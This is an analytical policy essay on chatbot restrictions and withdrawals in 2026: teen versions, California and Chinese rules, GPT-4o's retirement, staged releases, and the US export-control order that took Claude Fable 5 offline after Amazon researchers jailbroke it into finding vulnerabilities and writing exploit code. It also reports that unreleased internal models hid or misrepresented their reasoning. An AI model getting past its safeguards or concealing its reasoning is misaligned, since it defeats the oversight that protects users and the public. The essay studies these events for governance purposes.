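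### A different chatbot for teenagers

OpenAI kept ChatGPT available to teenagers but restricted it for them. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, for ages 13 to 17. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, reports that this version has stronger restrictions on content about suicide and self-harm and on romantic or sexual chats, and is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that the company automatically moves users to this version if they give an age in that range or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

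This design does less harm to adults who are mistaken for minors. On Character.AI, such an adult loses the conversations altogether, while on OpenAI's system they get a more cautious chatbot and can still ask it about a tax form. OpenAI can therefore treat more users as minors when it is unsure of their age. But a teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult still gets the adult version.

In 2025, researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, dieting and self-injury. It typically warned them, then gave them detailed and personalised plans. Anyone could test the new version, ChatGPT for Teens, by asking it the same questions and counting the dangerous answers. Fewer dangerous answers would show that the product had improved, but not that teenagers were healthier, since some might take their questions to another chatbot.

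California has chosen limits of this kind after rejecting something closer to a ban. In 2025 its legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of, for example, encouraging self-harm. No company can completely rule out such a reply, so the bill might have kept minors from using these chatbots at all. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it for that reason. In his veto message, which the California Legislature reproduces in a later analysis, he argued that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether".

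On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, most of which applies from July 2027. It covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so it probably includes some general-purpose chatbots, according to the lawyers Eichen and Leong in *Adam's Law* (2026). Companies must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, or encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). By default, a child may chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation to the next. Only a parent can change these settings.

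Companies must find out each user's age or treat everyone as a child. For apps, they will mostly rely on an age bracket that the phone's operating system passes on. On the web, where that information may be missing, the state's draft rules would not accept a user's own statement of age but would allow age estimates based on a user's face, identity documents, and cryptographic methods that confirm a user's age group without revealing anything else.

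SB 1119's time limits can fail to protect teenagers, and they can also restrict adults. The two-hour daily limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager can spend two hours with each of several companies' chatbots. Two hours is also long enough for a dangerous conversation. If a company chooses not to check ages, adults face the same limits until the company actually knows they aren't children.

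The law also gives companies a reason to exclude minors completely. A company that does so must check ages and publish its method, but it avoids the risk assessments, audits and parental controls. OpenAI evidently wants teenage customers and will probably accept those requirements. Small companies may not, and if enough of them turn minors away, teenagers could lose much of the access that Newsom's veto was meant to preserve.

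While the bill was still in draft, the Children's Advocacy Institute wanted it strengthened along the lines of AB 1064, and Oakland Privacy wanted it to protect adults too. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that called it too prescriptive and burdensome. Florida has asked a court to bar minors from ChatGPT.

### China's removal of persona chatbots

In April 2026, China's internet regulator and four other departments issued rules that limit companion features for all users. The rules took effect on 15 July and ban services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Companies must warn users against relying too heavily on companions and may not make replacing social interaction a goal of any service. The rules also protect minors from content that might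 trigger extreme emotions or unhealthy habits.

Alibaba and ByteDance responded by removing persona chatbots, characters that users could design and talk to, from their main assistants, Qwen and Doubao. People had used these characters not only for romance but also to practise languages and write scenes, as China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) noted. If the aim was to prevent emotional dependence, removing language tutors seems unnecessary.

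Some users were distraught. Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate, had talked to a character from a video game for more than five hours a day and credited it with pulling her out of a "spiral of self-doubt". She said the shutdown had effectively ended their relationship. Another young woman, Chen, had modelled a chatbot on her former boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She had hoped it would help her move on, but it made her cling to the past, and she came to value it more than her real memories of him. When Doubao closed the feature, she paid to build a replacement on another platform.

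Chen's experience supports the regulators' concern about dependence more than it supports their restrictions. She was dependent in the way the rules describe, and she went looking for another chatbot when hers was removed. Other users tried to revive their companions by uploading old chats to different apps. ByteDance directed users to Maoxiang, its app devoted to AI characters. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that she doubted the rules would do much to stop such services, because companies were working on alternatives (Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026)).

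There is direct evidence that some use moved elsewhere, but these reports don't show whether loneliness or dependence fell, or how many people grieved. Doubao had 382 million monthly users by June 2026, but nobody has published a recent count of those with a companion. Journalists also hear more from people who are upset than from people who are indifferent or relieved.

The rules' stated aims are about mental health and human relationships, but many Chinese users suspect another motive. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, thought the government wanted women to have more children. She had relied on AI when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. Removing AI companions does not give their users friends, and Zhang (2026), in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, argues that policymakers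 should find ways to support people who seek comfort from them.

How a company removes a companion may matter almost as much as whether it does. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, wants platforms to let users save their memories, move their characters and mourn. Qwen closed its characters at once, while Doubao gave users three months before deleting theirs. A researcher could compare the two groups' distress over the following year, if the users were otherwise similar. If the Doubao users recovered sooner, regulators would have good reason to require a notice period.

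### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI faced a similar reaction to a change that no government had ordered. On 7 August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a new model, GPT-5. Many users complained that they had lost a friend or a working partner, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

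For a 2026 paper, Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 social media posts from the "#Keep4o" protest. Some users had built the model into their work, and others were attached to it as a companion. Lai found that being denied a choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts came from people who had chosen to protest, so, like the interviews in China, they describe the distress but don't show how widespread it was.

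Opponents of removal can count this kind of distress as a harm that the company or regulator caused. Supporters can reply that someone who grieves for a chatbot was already dependent on it and would only have become more so. Both can be right about the same person, so to weigh the two arguments we would need to know how users were doing several months later, compared with similar users who had kept their companions.

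Protest also misleads a company about its users. The people most attached to GPT-4o were the most likely to demand it back, and OpenAI restored it. But the Raines and other families later sued over the same model, alleging that the warmth some users missed was what made it defective.

### Vetted access: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

A staged release is the restriction that disrupts users the least, because it applies before the public has the model and can depend on it. But it only works if the developer plans ahead.

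OpenAI made staged release famous in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued any text a user gave it. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the full one, with 1.5 billion. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, outside researchers studied the risks. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. The small difference suggested that releasing the full model would add little danger, which is the kind of evidence a staged release should produce.

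OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the precaution worked, or that the model posed little danger to begin with. By August, two graduate students had already built and published a copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. The delay therefore kept models of that kind to OpenAI and its partners for about six months. The public lost little by waiting, because few people urgently needed GPT-2.

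In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its ability to hack. Through Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use the model to find and fix security flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them in practice.

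Epoch AI's review strengthens the case for keeping the model from criminals, who profit from exploiting flaws. It leaves more doubt about how much the selected organisations gained, since defenders must find a flaw before they can repair it. The best measure of the programme's success would be how many more serious flaws these organisations repaired than they would have with older tools.

The head start lasted only about two months. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Until then, organisations outside the programme could benefit from repairs that others had made, but they could not use Mythos on their own systems. A small hospital is unlikely to be high on a company's list of partners, although it may be among the easiest targets.

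### Models that never leave the company

If a model seems too dangerous even for vetted outsiders, its developer can restrict it to its own staff. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November 2026 Axios article, Mills (2026) reported that people at both companies were debating whether to do this with future frontier models. More than two dozen unnamed sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

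Restricting such a model to internal use prevents outsiders from misusing it, but the company still uses it, often for the work in which a loss of control would be most serious, such as writing software and developing the next model. Mills attributes some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to unreleased models. Hugging Face was not a customer and had no say in whether anyone used the models.

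Anthropic made a similar objection. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Axios, adding that the company's responsibility begins during training and includes its own use of the model. The spokesperson said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That reply addresses concerns about a premature launch better than concerns about what happens before launch.

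The public also can't scrutinize a model that is only used internally. Millions of people noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but a company has far fewer staff, and many of them have a stake in its success. Some of Mills's sources said they feared executives would put profit before safety. Mills also reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a misleading account of it, which makes faults harder for even diligent staff to catch.

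As a compromise, insiders have suggested keeping the most powerful models in-house and selling narrower products built on them, for business, science or mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefit, and the company could refuse requests outside each product's purpose. The full model would still run on the company's servers, so it would need the same containment and monitoring as before.

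## The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, two months after restricting Mythos Preview to selected organisations, Anthropic launched a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had heavy safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of security partners. The US Commerce Department then barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so by the night of 12 June it had switched both off for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called this the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model.

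### From release to shutdown

Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 in its first days. Its researchers got past the safeguards and had the model identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

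The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company that it needed a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including those it employed. He warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had taken both models down by about 10 p.m. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

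Lutnick's letter restricted Fable 5 by nationality, so Americans could lawfully have kept using it. That makes it an odd response to a jailbreak, which American criminals could use as well as foreign ones. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model offline for everyone and knew that Anthropic had no other way to comply. Officials had first asked the company to withdraw the model entirely, which is some evidence for this view.

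Talks began that weekend, and by Sunday Anthropic had sent senior technical staff to Washington. By Tuesday 16 June the two sides were at an impasse, but two days later Politico reported that they were working on a deal. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after more than 18 days offline.

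Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 27 June that developers had found their automated work frozen halfway through a task, and that companies had rushed to replace the model with rivals, including cheaper Chinese ones. Customers who had adopted Fable 5 quickly could lose a lot. Anthropic had advertised that the payments company Stripe used it to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken Stripe's engineers over two months. But the model had been public for only three days, and most customers could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. The shutdown probably did more damage to customers' confidence that a model would stay available than to their work that month.

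### Two accounts of the same Friday

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump and was formerly his "AI czar", gave the government's version on X on 13 June. He said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model, he said, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Tom's Hardware reported that, in Sacks's account, the government then issued the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

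The night before, an unnamed official had told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, which could happen within a few weeks (Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 12 June). Anthropic could meet Sacks's condition by improving its filters, but it could do nothing to meet the official's, which depended on how fast federal agencies worked.

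Anthropic gave its account on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had seen the technique used to find a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It objected to "recalling a commercial model" over such a narrow flaw, and thought that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

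| Point | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it | What is documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Grave | Narrow, and no worse than what other models offer | Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, which Anthropic accepts |
| The release | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak could happen and went ahead | The government approved the release, or at least did not object | Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks were likely |
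| The warning | Officials pleaded with the company for hours | One call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes and no details | The letter came at 5:21 p.m. |
| The response | Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or pause the model | It never refused to fix anything | Fable 5 was still up when the letter came |

Some of these disagreements are smaller than they look, because both sides may be describing the same refusal. Sacks accused Anthropic of refusing either to fix the flaw or to pull the model. Sources close to the company have denied only that it refused to fix the flaw, and Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. If the deadline was 90 minutes, Anthropic could not have trained and tested a new filter in time, so its only real choice was whether to take the model down, and it chose not to.

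The accounts of the warning are harder to reconcile. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites three officials who described a frantic 24-hour effort to persuade the company. One official said that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to We Got This Covered, a website that retold Politico's reporting. Even by Anthropic's account, more than four hours passed between the call and the letter, and its executives were talking to officials for part of that time. Officials could have pleaded with the company during those hours, but it had little time to assess a threat that it says nobody would describe to it.

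Anthropic's supporters have also given two accounts of the government's consent. A source close to the company told Axios that it had notified the government several times of the planned release and that nobody objected. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic as saying it had received explicit approval. Axios published no document showing whether the government had approved the release or simply not objected. Officials had told the company that the release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI security, according to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. That order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, a week before the launch, made government vetting voluntary.

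### How serious the flaw was

Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of demonstration code, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If so, what Amazon's researchers obtained added almost no risk. Kimi K2.7 is also an open-weight model, so no order could have withdrawn it.

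This was Anthropic's own test, but one outsider who read Amazon's report came to a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She was not neutral, since Anthropic had shown her the report and she signed the letter against the order.

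We Got This Covered reported that a senior White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because Anthropic agrees that the technique worked. The two sides disagree about how much an attacker would gain from it, and the government has published no evidence on that.

The government could still argue that the jailbreak mattered because it showed the safeguards could be bypassed. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and only safeguards keep the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considers dangerous. If someone bypasses them once, even for something trivial, officials have reason to wonder what else people could get from the model. Anthropic's tests don't settle that question, because they cover only what Amazon's researchers extracted, not what a more determined attacker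 might have extracted with the same method.

Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers, small AI systems that check each request and answer and block the dangerous ones, to block many harmless requests too. A user who got slightly past them would therefore usually reach only material in this "safety margin", and Anthropic says Amazon's finding falls there. It says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. It also reports that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), who tested both the old and the new safeguards, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order. The researchers' verdict would be good evidence if CAISI published it.

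Anthropic's claim about halting all releases is right if any jailbreak is enough to remove a model, since no company knows how to build a model that nobody can jailbreak. But officials had a narrower standard in mind. One told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. That standard would have stopped very few releases in June 2026, but it would stop more as rival companies caught up.

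### What else was behind the order

The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials acted partly on a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that it had given a foreign telecommunications company access to the model. Anthropic says it cut that company off promptly when asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was released.

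Restricting access by nationality makes more sense as a response to Chinese spying than to a jailbreak, though it is hard to see why the restriction had to cover Canadians.

Critics suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were completely unrelated. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that claim harder to believe by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, could not tell whether the order was legal warfare against one company or extreme hawkishness, but called it "simply cartoonish" either way.

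Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. It had called Mythos too dangerous for general release and then sold the public a version of it with filters. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Days before the order, Amodei had also published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks.

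Girnus has a point about the politics, since a company that spends two months telling officials its model is dangerous can't be very surprised when they panic at news of a jailbreak. But the warnings described what the model could do without its safeguards, so they don't show that Amazon's researchers had unlocked any of those capabilities. Amodei had also asked for outside assessment and protection against political favouritism, and got neither. If a frank warning becomes grounds for a shutdown, other companies have a reason to understate what their models can do. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, Fortune (2026) reported.

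### The security professionals' letter

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, published an open letter on Sunday 14 June asking Lutnick to lift the order. It had over 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). SC Media counted 126 early the next week, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported nearly 150 on 16 June. The total later passed 300. The early signatories included executives or senior security staff from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos, Google and Nvidia.

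The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Defenders need AI to find and repair flaws in their own code before somebody else finds them, and the order had taken away the best models for this. Attackers could still use GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models or Kimi to do what Amazon's researchers had done. The signatories also pointed out that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the American ones.

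But defenders could switch models too, so they would lose more than attackers only if Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had given them something the alternatives did not. The signatories also wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that Fable 5's safeguards were so aggressive that security people had joked about them on launch day. Defenders did not lose much if the model they lost kept refusing security questions and others nearly matched it.

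Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, similarly complained that the letter's statements contradicted each other, and noted that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat.

The argument is stronger for Mythos 5. Its users were vetted defenders who worked with far fewer filters. American partners lost access for two weeks, and others lost it for longer. Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a complete automated attack, an ability that professional testers use to find out which flaws matter. So the users Anthropic had checked most carefully lost the most, although the jailbreak was in Fable 5. Nobody has published a measure of the loss, but Anthropic's partners could produce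 one by comparing how many serious flaws they repaired in the second half of June with how many they repaired in the weeks before and after.

The signatories accepted restrictions that went no further than public safety required. They wanted officials to consult industry and academia, make AI rules through a democratic process, and give companies "appropriate time" to fix a fault, according to Defense One (2026).

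### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department relied on its Export Administration Regulations, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described it as unprecedented to extend such controls to AI models and to the provision of access to them. The legal case for the order has to run roughly like this:

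1. BIS may send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence.
2. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export. Releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.
3. Anyone who lets a foreign national use Fable 5 is exporting or releasing its technology.
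4. Anthropic therefore needs a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, uses the model.

The first two steps are established law. BIS has used "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and they take effect at once, without public consultation. But the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one rule Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while his order covered the citizens of every foreign country. He also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. In addition, he cited a broader power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

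The third step is the difficult one. Suppose a French engineer working in Chicago asks Fable 5 why her program keeps crashing. She gets back a few paragraphs of text, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so it is unclear what technology Anthropic has released to her.

Rozenshtein considers three answers. First, the weights are clearly technology, but a foreign user never receives them, so a control on weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Second, the text a user receives could count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all answers to all foreigners only if Anthropic's filters could not identify the dangerous ones, which the two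 sides disputed. Third, access itself could be an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend them to remote access. The bill suggests that many legislators thought the power was missing, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove a doubt.

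Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "at least facially plausible", but he was writing on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess at its legal basis. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with the letter available, casts more doubt on the framework. Lutnick had named the two models as the controlled items and did not mention particular outputs, which weakens the theory that dangerous answers were the export. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that the mere possibility of access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

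The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, the training of a rival model on another model's answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If answers can carry a model's abilities abroad, then giving access to the model starts to resemble exporting it slowly. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled person can laboriously work back from a finished program to its human-readable code, yet the regulations do not count giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. The comparison is good, though rivals seem to practise distillation on a scale that makes it doubtful the work is laborious. Still, distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so the risk could justify limits on bulk use, but hardly a ban on the engineer in Chicago.

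According to the essay, other legal routes look no better. BIS could have used a listed category for model weights, but in May 2025 it rescinded the rule that would have created one. Sanctions law covers some cloud services but exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

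No court has settled whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate it, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said it had a contractual right to the model, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", and that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Fable 5 had been available for only three days, which makes "integral" a strong claim. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and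 without process".

In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. BIS has withdrawn the letter but has not abandoned the legal interpretation it was based on.

### The terms of return

On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it had trained a new classifier with the government's help. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Harmless requests made during routine coding and debugging are also blocked more often than before.

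The 99% is a rate per attempt, and it applies to one technique, not to jailbreaks in general. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need, and its monitoring might notice a user who kept trying.

Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false alarms, but a hypothetical example shows why even a low rate matters. Suppose programmers send Fable 5 ten million requests a day, 100 of which are attempts to use Amazon's technique, and the classifier stops 99 of those attempts. If it also wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of ordinary requests, that is 50,000 a day, or about 500 for every attempt it stops. That could be justified to prevent serious attacks, but not if the attacker can get the same help from Claude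 Haiku 4.5.

The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

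The two sides had argued for over two weeks about how serious one jailbreak was, with no agreed way to measure it. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (merely informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results:

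- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find out about it?

If the answer to the first question is "no further at all", the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell that month would have been serious, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

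On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would also score zero. It isn't surprising that a company in a dispute would design a scale that favors it, and officials who thought the flaw was serious would have answered the first question differently. The scale would still have helped, because people could test how serious the flaw was in an afternoon by giving the same task to other models.

It also has the weakness of any measure of marginal risk whose baseline changes. The same dangerous help will score lower each year as other models get better at hacking.

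Who does the scoring may matter more than the formula. Four days before the controls ended, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a fairly similar set of questions in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). But it wanted CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and then base the response on the results. In June, officials seem to have issued the order about a day after Jassy's phone call.

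### Whether the shutdown won these terms

The new classifier is the change that the order most plausibly caused. Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak before Jassy told Bessent, so Anthropic could have acted without any pressure. But Anthropic regarded the behaviour as routine defensive work, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first response was that "this is not a real issue". If Anthropic believed that, it had little reason to annoy its customers by blocking the behaviour.

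Even if the order was needed to get Anthropic to train the classifier, the shutdown may not have been. Lutnick could have given Anthropic two weeks to train it before the controls took effect, with Fable 5 still online, much as Italy's authority could have sent OpenAI its conditions with a deadline. If Anthropic was right about the flaw, the delay would have exposed nobody to any new risk, but if Sacks was right, it might have been very dangerous, and the government would have been justified in refusing to wait. The case for the shutdown therefore depends on evidence the government has not published.

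It had less influence on the other terms. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years, and the executive order of 2 June had already set up voluntary vetting, so the promise of early access extends an existing arrangement. The severity scale, however, seems to have come out of the dispute, since by 18 June the two sides were reportedly discussing a joint way to judge future jailbreaks. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to accept whatever terms would bring the model back. Bove concluded that the deal largely restored the situation of two weeks earlier.

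The outcome shows less sign of the unnamed official's condition, that the government must first harden its own defences. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal of the controls to BIS's evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach people who should not have them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The terms DW listed from his letter to Anthropic include detecting and addressing security risks, but that is a task for the company. If agencies used the 18 days to secure their own systems, a list of their repairs would be the best evidence that the shutdown achieved something a new filter could not.

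## Who should be able to order a withdrawal, and by what test

Many people who objected to the Fable 5 order accepted that a government should have some power of this kind. Transformer called the American arrangement "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", but agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. This agreement doesn't settle which authority should hold the power or what it should have to show before using it.

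### Who can order one now

Several authorities can already force a company to withdraw or restrict a chatbot, although legislators wrote most of their powers for other purposes.

| Authority | What it has to find | Strongest measure | When a court gets involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| National data-protection authority in the EU (GDPR, Article 58) | A breach of data-protection law | A temporary or permanent ban on processing personal data | Afterwards, if the company appeals |
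| European Commission (AI Act, Article 93) | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Afterwards, if the company appeals |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC Act, Section 5) | An unfair or deceptive practice | An order to stop the practice | Afterwards, or beforehand if the agency wants a quick injunction |
| State attorney general (state consumer and nuisance law) | A breach of state law | An injunction | Beforehand, because only a judge can grant one |
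| US federal government (executive order of June 2026) | Nothing, because the scheme is voluntary | None under the order itself | Not at all |

Article 58 also lets a data-protection authority issue a warning or a reprimand, or order a company to comply by a set date. But these powers only concern personal data, so if a chatbot explains how to make a poison but misuses no one's data, the authority can't act. Italy's authority would also find it harder to repeat its 2023 order against ChatGPT, because OpenAI now answers mainly to the Irish regulator. Under Article 66, other national authorities can still take urgent measures on their own territory, but for three months at most.

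The European Commission's powers under Article 93 over general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on, began on 2 August 2026. The Commission may "request" a measure, and a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold talks with the company and make any promises the company offers legally binding.

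Article 93 is oddly vague about the most drastic measures. The Commission can ask a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". For a withdrawal or recall, the article sets only the general condition that the request be "necessary and appropriate". The general principle of proportionality still applies, but a company can't tell from the article what evidence would justify withdrawing its model.

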